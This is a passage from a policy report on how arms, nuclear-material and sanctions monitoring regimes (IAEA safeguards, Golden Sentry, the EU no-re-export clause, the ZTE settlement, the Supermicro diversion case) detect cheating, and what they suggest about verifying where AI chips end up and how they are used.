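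According to SABC News' *Some US officials say in internal memo Israel may be violating international*, four State Department bureaus had called Israel's assurances "neither credible nor reliable" and cited eight examples of military action. Other parts of the department favoured accepting the assurances. They forced officials to state their views but gave nobody new access to the facts, and the State Department received no extra resources for the work.

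Shetty (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden's Arms Transfers Policy*, reported that the Trump administration revoked the memorandum on 21 February 2025. Reuters could not independently confirm that the written order existed, but two American officials and another source said they had been told of the revocation. The revocation came a few months before the new administration would have had to publish its own assessment of Israel. The monitoring law and the promises in ordinary sales contracts remain.

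### Paying for closer checks

Some sales come with much more intrusive monitoring. Pakistan accepted American technical teams at the bases that house its newer F-16 fighters. In 2019 the State Department approved a possible $125 million sale to continue this support, with 60 contractors helping to oversee F-16 operations. The notice to Congress described their work as round-the-clock end-use monitoring. People who live on an air base can notice when aircraft leave and return, which an annual inventory cannot show.

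Pakistan did not fully comply even under this monitoring. In August 2019 a senior State Department official complained in a letter to Pakistan's air force chief that Pakistan had moved F-16s and American missiles to bases the United States had not approved. The letter later reached the press. The monitoring continued, and in February 2025 the Trump administration exempted about $397 million for the programme from a freeze on foreign aid. Close monitoring made the breach easier to establish, but the United States still had to decide how to respond.

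Germany and Switzerland instead make some sales on the condition that they can visit the buyer to check the weapons. German officials began these checks in 2017, starting with small arms sold to governments outside the European Union and NATO. A buyer that refuses a check or breaks its promise can expect no further deliveries. Switzerland strengthened its checks after a Swiss hand grenade sold to the UAE turned up in Syria in 2012. A journalist's photograph revealed this case too.

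Swiss inspections have found at least one serious breach. In 2018 officials went to Lebanon to inspect 40 assault rifles and submachine guns that Switzerland had supplied about two years earlier. The buyer had promised to keep the weapons and allow inspections, but the officials could find only nine. Switzerland then stopped arms exports to Lebanon, though it gave up little by doing so because the sale was tiny.

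### India's objection

Many governments feel that foreign inspectors on their bases infringe their sovereignty. Inspectors may learn where a country keeps its weapons and how ready they are, and a seller that can restrict how the weapons are used may gain influence over the buyer's wars. India's state auditor raised such concerns in 2008 about a second-hand American naval ship, which came with inspection rights and limits on offensive use.

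India and the United States negotiated monitoring terms separately for each purchase until July 2009, when they agreed on a standard text for future sales during a visit by Secretary of State Hillary Clinton. Opposition parties in India's parliament protested that it undermined the country's sovereignty. As a compromise, American officials could verify the equipment, but only at a time and place acceptable to India. India could bring an item to the inspectors instead of letting them into an operational base. India later bought American transport aircraft and attack helicopters.

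Under these terms an inspector can still check a serial number, but can't surprise the buyer or see how the buyer normally uses the weapon. With enough notice, a buyer that has lent equipment to someone else could also retrieve it before the check. The seller can limit this by choosing serial numbers at random and giving the buyer little time to produce the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar arrangement for chips, in which owners send in randomly chosen chips at short notice. This could suit data centre owners who don't want foreign officials inside, but inspecting a chip elsewhere reveals little about who was recently using it.

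## How nuclear inspectors look for missing material

Golden Sentry officers can try to resolve every missing missile, because missiles are separate items with serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors often deal with powder, liquid or gas, and a plant that handles tonnes of it always loses track of a little. Inspectors have therefore had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly they need to detect the loss.

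The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them and to let the agency check its nuclear material. The agency calls these checks safeguards. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and aims instead for "credible assurances" and a risk of early detection high enough to deter cheating.

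### Turning "no diversion" into numbers

The basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Below that level, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material would need more enrichment first.

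These figures allow for waste in manufacturing, so they are larger than the amount that ends up in a weapon. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Some weapons specialists have argued for decades that the official figures are too high because a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less. The figures are a convention, but they give inspectors a definite amount of missing material to look for.

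The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how fast a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts. In estimating these times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Usual interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
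| Either material inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The monthly interval is a compromise, since a fully prepared state could finish the parts before the next visit.

Planners also choose a detection probability, meaning the chance that a given amount of checking reveals a violation of a given size. For fresh reactor fuel, for example, inspectors might count every item and measure enough of them to have a 50% chance of catching a gross defect. That sounds low, but a state that has to get through two such inspections, each with an independent sample, has only a 25% chance of escaping both. (A later section works through the sampling formula for a chip sale.)

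### Balancing the books

Reactor fuel assemblies are easy to account for because each is a separate, numbered item. Loose material has to go on the scales. At intervals the operator measures everything in the plant and closes the accounts:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the inventory at the start of the period, X is everything added during it, Y is everything removed, and PE is the inventory the operator finds at the end. If all the measurements were perfect and complete, MUF would be zero unless material had gone missing.

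Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and finds 118.5 kg at the end. Its MUF is 100 + 500 − 480 − 118.5 = 1.5 kg.

The significance of a 1.5 kg MUF depends on how precise the measurements are. If each of the four figures has a standard error of 0.5%, the errors are about 0.5, 2.5, 2.4 and 0.6 kg. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a standard error of about 3.6 kg for MUF, so measurement error alone could easily produce a result of 1.5 kg. If inspectors investigate whenever MUF exceeds 5.8 kg, they will have a false alarm about one year in twenty and will catch a theft of 8 kg about 73% of the time.

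Suppose that ten times as much plutonium passes through the plant and the measurements are equally good. The standard error grows to about 35 kg, and the alarm level has to rise to 58 kg to keep false alarms equally rare. A theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm only 8% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were stolen. The largest commercial reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, are designed to handle even more plutonium.

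Closing the accounts every month helps inspectors detect a quick theft. In the larger plant, they would catch a single removal of 8 kg about 84% of the time. But a thief could take two-thirds of a kilogram each month and have 8 kg within a year, and the chance of an alarm in any one month would rise only from 5% to about 8%. Adding the monthly results together brings back the large annual error. The agency calls quick theft abrupt diversion and slow theft protracted diversion, and its inspection goals cover both.

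In real plants, some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate the amount. A dishonest operator can also falsify the records, so inspectors take their own measurements and compare them with the operator's.

The IAEA's rules for removing nuclear material from the accounts are stricter than those the Pentagon used in Ukraine, where a missile came off the overdue list once Ukrainian forces reported firing it. Before a state can write off material as used up or lost, the agency itself must determine that the material is gone or that nobody can practicably recover it. When material crosses a border, safeguards in the exporting country end only once the receiving country has assumed responsibility for it. A similar rule might have prevented some of the confusion over donated Stingers.

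### Seals, cameras and the unbroken record

Remeasuring everything at every visit would take too long, so inspectors try to make sure that material they have already measured stays where it is. After checking a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that is hard to open and reclose without leaving a trace. One traditional type is a small metal capsule with a unique pattern of marks inside. The agency photographs the marks before use and compares them with the photographs after an inspector removes the seal. Electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and record each time someone opens it.

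Seals work for material that stays in place. Where staff have to move items, as in a used-fuel pool, the agency installs cameras in tamper-indicating housings. Inspectors collect the images at their next visit or, if the state allows it, receive data remotely.

If the seals are intact and the camera images are complete, inspectors can still rely on last month's measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they have to measure again, which is inconvenient but usually works if the gap is short and they know what material should be there.

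### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq passed its inspections during the 1980s. Inspectors visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and accounted for the reactor fuel there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not entered. In 1990 Iraq had also started a rushed effort to extract bomb material from the fuel that inspectors were counting, but the war interrupted it.

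The accounts of Iraq's declared material had been correct but incomplete. The agency was already formally responsible for checking all nuclear material in such a country, declared or not, but inspectors concentrated on declared sites and had few ways to look for others.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment, and give inspectors access to more places. If the agency then finds no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first drew that conclusion in 1999.

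Inspectors now also plan their checks for each country as a whole. In acquisition path analysis, they list the technically plausible routes to a bomb, without judging whether the government wants one. One route might start with used fuel from a declared store, continue with secret processing at a declared plant, and finish with metal production at a hidden site. Inspectors look for the steps where a check would be most useful.

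Inspectors tested North Korea's declaration in a different way, by estimating when its plutonium had been separated. In 1992 the government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the processing plant and analysed the particles. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, which then builds up as one isotope, plutonium-241, decays. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of a little over 14 years, so about 5% of it decays in the first year and about 13% in three years. The proportion of americium therefore shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations over several years.

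In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomacy delayed the weapons programme but did not end it, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found strong evidence of a false declaration within months of starting work, a much better result than in any of the arms cases, but governments still had to decide how to respond.

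### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared uranium until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. In September Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but in November it declared the agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

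The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), puts Iran's stockpile on the first day of the bombing at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. This contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports a warning from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that the stockpile could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran decided to build them.

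Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA had a nearly complete account of Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg, which contained less than a fifth of a significant quantity, from Iranian information and the plants' operating records. Since the strikes, the IAEA has been unable to give the stockpile's size, composition or location. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the 60% uranium probably survived.

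Satellite pictures have been a weak substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images gave the agency a good reason to ask for a visit, but they did not show what the vehicles were carrying.

The agency sent its newest report to member states on 13 November 2026. In September, inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, whose reactor runs on uranium enriched to only 4.5%, but they still had no access to the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to see it the next day. The bombing prevented the visit, and inspectors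 still do not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not continue while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, the Associated Press reported. Iran also worried that information from inspections might leak, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. A government that expects an attack has reason to keep the location of its uranium secret. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

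By the agency's timetable, inspectors should check such material every month, so they have missed about 17 checks in a row. If they return and find only 350 kg, weighing it would not show where the rest is. It could be under rubble, in another tunnel or in a secret plant. The agency has not concluded that Iran diverted the uranium, but it warned Iran in January that it would be unable to rule out diversion without reports and access.

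Some of the gaps began before the war. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and since then the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. This makes the missing uranium more worrying, because a state with hidden centrifuges could use them to enrich a hidden stockpile further.

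### Counting chips

Each AI chip has a serial number, so its owner can account for chips with almost no measurement error. This makes slow theft much harder to hide than at a plutonium plant, where a loss of 8 kg could fall within the measurement error. If a data centre loses ten chips a month, a full count at the end of the year will find 120 missing.

The seller also has a better starting point than nuclear inspectors. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and they know how many they have shipped, whereas many countries mine uranium. Chips become harder to track after they leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald describe a handful of large distributors that sell to a much more scattered network of resellers around the world, and they think following the full paper trail of every chip would not be feasible.

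BIS does not have the accounts either. Its licence applications and export filings record what sellers have shipped in total, not what a data centre holds now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald note that one group of pre-approved data centres already has to keep such logs and report twice a year. Extending this duty to other buyers would be an improvement at little cost, and inspectors could not do much without it, because they can't tell that chips are missing unless they know which ones should be in the building.

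Most of the tricks that nuclear inspectors prepare for would also work with chips. The IAEA lists the methods on the left, and the chip versions are easy to derive from them.

| Nuclear method | What a chip owner could do |
|---|---|
| Replace missing fuel with dummy assemblies | Put the right labels on servers that don't work |
| Borrow material from another plant during an inspection | Bring in servers from another data centre |
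| Overstate shipments or discarded material | Report working chips as broken |
| Tamper with seals or cameras | Fake a video tour or alter equipment logs |
| Obstruct access | Demand long notice or refuse entry |

Serial numbers make it harder to pass off a borrowed server, since it has the wrong number, but they do little against someone willing to print new labels. Nuclear inspectors use radiation measurements to tell real fuel from dummies. A chip inspector could switch the server on and run a computation on it. The Supermicro case, described in a later section, shows why that check would be worthwhile.

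### How many missing chips would matter

Governments have not agreed on a "significant quantity" for chips. The closest American equivalent is the November rule's limit on serving Chinese companies, about 760 H100s. BIS set that figure for licensing, not as a target for inspectors.

One could try to derive a figure for chips as the nuclear agency did, by working backwards from the dangerous product. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, about 800 H100s could reach the European threshold in a year, or about 3,200 in three months.

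This calculation shows why a fixed significant quantity for chips would be hard to defend. A developer with half the necessary chips can train for twice as long, whereas a bomb maker with half the necessary plutonium cannot make up the shortfall by waiting. Training methods also become more efficient, so the number of chips needed for a given model falls over time, while the amount of plutonium needed for a given bomb design stays the same. Someone who only wants to run a stolen model may need just a few machines. Officials would therefore have to define a significant quantity of chips for a specific purpose and period, and revise it often.

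If a dangerous training run takes about three months, inspectors have to notice missing chips within weeks to interrupt it. A yearly count like Golden Sentry's would often come too late.

Hidden sites would be a serious problem for chip inspectors, as they were for nuclear inspectors in Iraq. A cluster of 760 H100s needs roughly a megawatt of electricity, which many ordinary industrial buildings can draw, and it leaves no radioactive dust for inspectors to find. The best evidence of such a cluster may be chips missing from declared sites, which is another reason to keep accurate records there.

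### Rights of entry and rented chips

Treaties give nuclear inspectors a right of entry that American officials do not have at a Malaysian data centre. Iran shows that even a treaty right achieves little when a state refuses to honour it. Still, Iran's refusal breached a public obligation and put the country on the agenda of a 35-nation board every quarter. A company that turned away a chip inspector might lose its supplier, but its refusal would get little public attention.

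Conditions on chip sales most resemble the agency's older agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan, which cover only particular materials and facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency found everything covered by these agreements still in peaceful use. Yet India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has some, all made with material outside the agreements. Similarly, inspectors could find every chip in one batch in compliance and still learn nothing about the buyer's other chips.

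Nuclear inspectors also face a version of the remote access problem. A state can put its own undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, wait while some of it turns into plutonium, and take it out again. All the declared fuel is still there, so the accounts balance. The IAEA calls this misuse, and its inspectors watch for it by checking how the plant works as well as what it contains. Their advantage is that the uranium must physically enter and leave the building, whereas a customer who rents chips can send in data and take away a trained model over the network.

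Continuity of knowledge matters more for a chip's use than for its location. After a month without monitoring, an inspector can count the chips again, but can't reconstruct what they computed unless something recorded it at the time.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) look for ways to make such a record. They consider how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. They describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If a state defeats one layer, the others provide a backup.

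Several proposed methods for checking how AI chips are used resemble the test that caught North Korea, because they compare a declaration with physical evidence that the declarer doesn't fully control. Devices could record the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure signals such as power use to estimate how much computing took place. A checker could also repeat part of a declared computation and see whether the result matched. A data centre that claimed to be running product recommendations while it trained a large model would have to falsify all this evidence consistently.

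Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined cheat, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their seals and sampling. The layers that rely on people depend less on new inventions. In 1991, for example, a defector helped lead inspectors to Iraq's secret enrichment programme.

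## Sanctions evasion: electronics for Russia and the ZTE settlement

Unlike nuclear inspectors, who usually know which buildings to visit, officials trying to keep Western electronics out of Russian weapons have no list of sites to check, because the goods are ordinary commercial parts that private traders can resell several times. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, analysts have therefore relied largely on customs statistics to judge how well the export bans work. People who smuggle AI chips also use middlemen in third countries, so this method and its limits are relevant there too.

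The European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan share a "common high priority" list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The list includes integrated circuits, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

### Goods that never arrive

Transshipment means sending goods to their final destination through a third country. Much of it is legitimate, but it can also hide the real buyer from the seller. For example, a trader in Kazakhstan might order German machine parts and resell them to a Russian arms factory.

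Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan suit this trade because they are in a customs union with Russia, so goods move among the four countries with few checks. European freight bound for the first three can also cross Russia by land. The EU did not restrict this transit at first, so a driver carrying goods to Kyrgyzstan could unload them in Russia.

Analysts can detect the missing goods with mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with another country's recorded imports. For example, Germany might record $10 million of machine parts leaving for Kyrgyzstan in a year, while Kyrgyzstan records only $5 million arriving. Some mismatch is normal. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and import values tend to be a little higher than export values because they include freight and insurance. A sudden fall in the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports, however,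 is suspicious.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, looked for such a fall in trade data for 2017 to 2023. The data cover more than 5,000 product codes, about 2,200 of which include goods under EU sanctions. Until 2021, the imports recorded by Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan roughly matched the exports that European countries recorded. The ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports dropped by more than 40 percentage points in 2022 and fell further in 2023. In each of those two years, more than $2 billion of goods recorded as exports were missing from the import records.

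To find out whether sanctions were responsible, the economists compared trade before and after the sanctions, with these three countries and with the rest of the world, and in sanctioned and other goods. European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about 25–45% more than exports of other goods. The three countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to other goods. Sanctioned goods were also more likely to go missing in transit. The economists found no sign that these differences were developing before the war.

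This is strong evidence of evasion overall, but it can't be used to identify smugglers or to prove anything about a single shipment. Unsanctioned goods went missing too, perhaps because many Western companies had voluntarily stopped selling to Russia. The extra European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries equalled only about 10% of the direct trade that Russia lost. Chinese and Turkish exporters did more to fill the gap.

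Far fewer goods went missing on the way to neighbouring countries outside the customs union. Chupilkin and colleagues think this is because border officials there record whether goods have left the union. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, missing trade in those goods fell somewhat relative to other goods. The rule seems to have helped, but it came a year after the invasion, and traders had set up the new routes within two to four months of the sanctions.

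Mirror statistics would be too coarse to detect AI chip smuggling reliably. One customs code covers processors and controllers of every kind, so a few hundred smuggled AI chips could easily go unnoticed in a large country's total. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, no goods cross a border, so the rental creates no mismatch between the two countries' records.

### What Russia still buys, and at what price

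The KSE Institute (2024), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. According to bne IntelliNews, the institute found that most of the goods it studied came through intermediaries in third countries, and that almost half were made for companies from countries that had imposed the controls.

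The institute's newer figures are more encouraging. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) find in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the value of Russia's imports of priority goods has been down by more than half for an extended period. Direct exports from the sanctioning countries have almost disappeared, and China's share has risen from 25–30% before the war to roughly three-quarters or more.

The tracker shows a steep fall soon after the controls began, while the earlier report found imports nearly back to normal in 2023. These estimates are hard to reconcile and should not be joined into one trend. The tracker also misses some imports, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022 and Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on what other countries report exporting to Russia. A German part that is recorded as an export to Kazakhstan but ends up in Russia would not appear. They estimate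 that their data cover 97–98% of Russia's imports, but that figure can hardly allow for goods recorded under a false destination.

Microelectronics are a particular concern. For processors and some other integrated circuits, Hong Kong took over much of the trade with Russia that the sanctioning countries had given up. Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that many of these products may still be Western-made and reach Russia by a different route.

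In 2025 Russia paid about four times as much for priority goods from China as China's other customers did, a mark-up of about 300%. Across all suppliers, its mark-up over world prices has been below 50% for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. Both figures can be right because the first compares Russia's price with what China charges other customers, while the second compares it with world prices. For example, if China sells a part elsewhere for $10, the world average is $30 and Russia pays $40, the mark-up is 300% over China's usual price but only 33% over the world price.

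These mark-ups are a rough guide to the cost of evasion, because Russia already paid China extra in 2021 and may now be buying better models within each category. The results also depend heavily on how analysts treat extreme prices, and the China figures stop in August 2025. The mark-up did not immediately rise after the United States threatened, in December 2023, to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry.

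The controls on Russia probably pass Avellar and Grunewald's test of making evasion more expensive. They have also reduced the quantity of controlled goods Russia gets. But a government at war will pay four times the normal price for a machine tool it can't do without, and Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

### The EU's "no re-export" clause

The EU has also used private contracts to try to stop resale. Article 12g of its main sanctions regulation requires exporters of priority goods, firearms, jet fuel and aviation goods to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts. This clause is probably the closest legal parallel to a no-diversion clause for chips. The requirement took effect on 20 March 2024 for contracts signed since 19 December 2023, and at the start of 2025 for older contracts. Sales to the United States, Japan, Britain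 and several other partner countries are exempt, as are contracts with foreign public authorities.

Exporters can choose their own wording, but the clause must include remedies strong enough to deter a breach. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) offers a template under which the buyer promises to:

- not sell or export the goods to Russia, or for use there, directly or indirectly
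- do its best to stop later resellers from doing so
- run a monitoring system to detect such resales
- tell the exporter at once about any problems
- answer the exporter's questions about compliance within two weeks

If the buyer breaks the first three promises, the exporter can end the contract and demand a penalty. The penalty is a percentage of the contract's value or of the price of the goods, whichever is higher, and the template leaves the percentage blank.

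Only the exporter can enforce these promises against the buyer. National authorities supervise the exporter, which must be able to show them that the contract contains the clause and must report any breach it learns of. The Commission's guidance does not provide for anyone to visit the buyer. An exporter that asks awkward questions may lose a customer or find a breach it has to report, so many exporters will be tempted to include the clause and ask nothing further.

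The clause is also weak against resellers further down the chain, who never signed it. The EU's April 2026 rules on selling oil tankers address this by requiring buyers to pass the same obligations on. The law firm Roschier's summary, *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package*, says a seller is not liable for a buyer's breach if the seller did its research and obtained the promises. This is fair to honest sellers but gives them little reason to keep watching after the sale.

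The Commission says the clause deters resale but gives no evidence, and trade figures since then are not encouraging. According to draft EU data reported by RFE/RL, EU exports of metalworking machines and communications equipment to Kyrgyzstan were nearly 800% above pre-invasion levels in the first ten months of 2025, when the clause was in force. Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia had risen by about 1,200%.

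These figures show that the clause did not stop the trade, but not whether it reduced the amount. They compare 2025 with the period before the invasion, so much of the increase could have happened before the clause took effect in March 2024, and the trade might have been even larger without it. A better test would compare goods covered by the clause with similar uncovered goods, before and after that date. Chupilkin and colleagues' data can't be used for this test because they end in December 2023.

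In April 2026 the EU banned all exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, this was the first time the EU had used its power to restrict exports to a country because of evasion there, and officials based the decision on trade data. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) quotes the EU's finding of a "systematic and persistent failure" by Kyrgyzstan to prevent the trade. Officials could tell from trade data that goods were being diverted through a country, but not which buyers to refuse. The ban also blocked sales to Kyrgyz companies that wanted the machines for their own use, and it came four years after the routes had opened.

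A clause like the EU's in chip sales contracts would also need to cover remote access explicitly. The requirement to answer questions within two weeks would be worth copying, especially if both the government and the seller could ask them.

### ZTE's false letters

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had much more to lose than a trader in Kyrgyzstan. In March 2017 it admitted to 380 violations of US export rules. It had conspired to build telecoms networks in Iran with American equipment and had illegally shipped equipment to North Korea. Ninety-six of the violations concerned its efforts to obstruct the investigation. The company set up a team to destroy evidence and made the members sign secrecy agreements with a penalty of about $150,000. It also gave false information to its own outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed it on to the government.

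ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a seven-year ban on receiving American goods, on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement. ZTE separately pleaded guilty and received three years of probation under an independent monitor, according to the US Department of Justice.

In two letters, sent in November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the government that it had punished or would punish 39 employees involved in the violations. On 2 February 2018 BIS asked for an update on every person named, including their pay and bonuses. According to the order BIS published in the Federal Register, ZTE did not send the promised letters of reprimand until about a month after that request, and all but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE admitted in March that it had made false statements.

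BIS caught this lie by requesting records, without visiting anyone. This worked because BIS asked for details that ZTE could not easily invent and because the settlement obliged the company to answer truthfully. Asking a data centre for its customer invoices could likewise reveal more than a general assurance that it serves no forbidden customers.

On 15 April 2018, BIS activated the ban, reasoning that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE honest, paying another $300 million was unlikely to do so. ZTE had argued that it would have been irrational to lie on purpose and risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company". BIS replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation.

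### Why the ban hurt, and why it ended

American companies supplied an estimated 25–30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra. The order barred anyone from supplying ZTE with items subject to US export rules or servicing the American goods it already had. ZTE announced in early May that its major operations had ceased, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

BIS could enforce its ban on ZTE without access to the company's factories by relying on a limited number of large suppliers, many of them American, that had a lot to lose by disobeying. A ban on a small trader is much less effective, because the owner can start another company.

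The ban also hurt ZTE's American suppliers, and ZTE was useful in the trade talks then under way between the United States and China. On 13 May President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. IR Global's *Export Ban on Chinese Company to be Lifted in Light of Fine* notes that he also cited the harm to the American suppliers. According to Thompson Hine, Trump acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. Fortune (2018) reported that saving ZTE was one of China's priorities. Some members of Congress tried to keep the ban, according to *ZTE Pays $1 Billion Fine to U.S. Over Sanctions Violations* (Borak, 2018).

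The Bureau of Industry and Security's formal reason for lifting the ban was that ZTE had paid $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, as a new settlement required (*Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018). The ban had lasted 89 days out of a planned seven years.

### Escrow and an outside monitor

The *Superseding Settlement Agreement* between ZTE and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years. If BIS decides that ZTE has broken the terms, the bank must hand over as much of the money as BIS demands. BIS had also suspended part of the 2017 penalty, but ZTE still held that money, so the government would have had to collect it from a company abroad.

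ZTE also had to replace its boards and dismiss its senior leadership within 30 days. It agreed to let American officials check how it used controlled goods in China, outside the usual arrangement between the two governments. BIS could also choose to activate another ten-year ban. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

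The most unusual term requires ZTE to pay for a special compliance coordinator chosen by BIS. The coordinator serves for the ten years with at least six staff, has access to ZTE's employees, records and buildings, and reports equally to BIS and ZTE's leaders. ZTE can't dismiss the coordinator and can't hire them until five years after the order ends. The US Department of Commerce (2018) announced its choice that August. At a company that rents out chips, a similar monitor could compare contracts, payments and usage records to find out who uses the chips.

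It is harder to say whether all this made ZTE obey the law. The company accepted the new terms within two months of losing its suppliers, so the ban gave the United States bargaining power. But ZTE had been under threat of a ban since March 2017 and still sent its second false letter that July. It may have expected nobody to check, or doubted that Washington would carry out the threat.

Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement through alleged bribery in South America and elsewhere. A renewed ban was possible, and ZTE still bought chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD.

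After the 2018 reversal, large chip buyers could hope to be rescued from a cutoff, because cutting off a major customer costs American suppliers sales and may upset a trade deal. Taking money from an escrow account is a more believable threat because it costs the suppliers almost nothing. But the deposit has to be large enough to matter to the buyer. ZTE's $400 million deposit was about a third of its profit for 2024, and BIS had already judged that a $300 million penalty would not reform the company.

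## The Supermicro case: an inspection and dummy servers

BIS detected ZTE's false letters by asking for pay records. In December 2025 it checked some AI servers the more traditional way, by sending an officer to inspect them in a warehouse that a Southeast Asian company had rented. According to American prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China, and the warehouse held replicas that didn't work.

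The servers came from Super Micro Computer, usually called Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips.

### What prosecutors allege

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

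Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives at the Southeast Asian company, known only as "Company-1", order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

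Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, but they give a dollar figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there.

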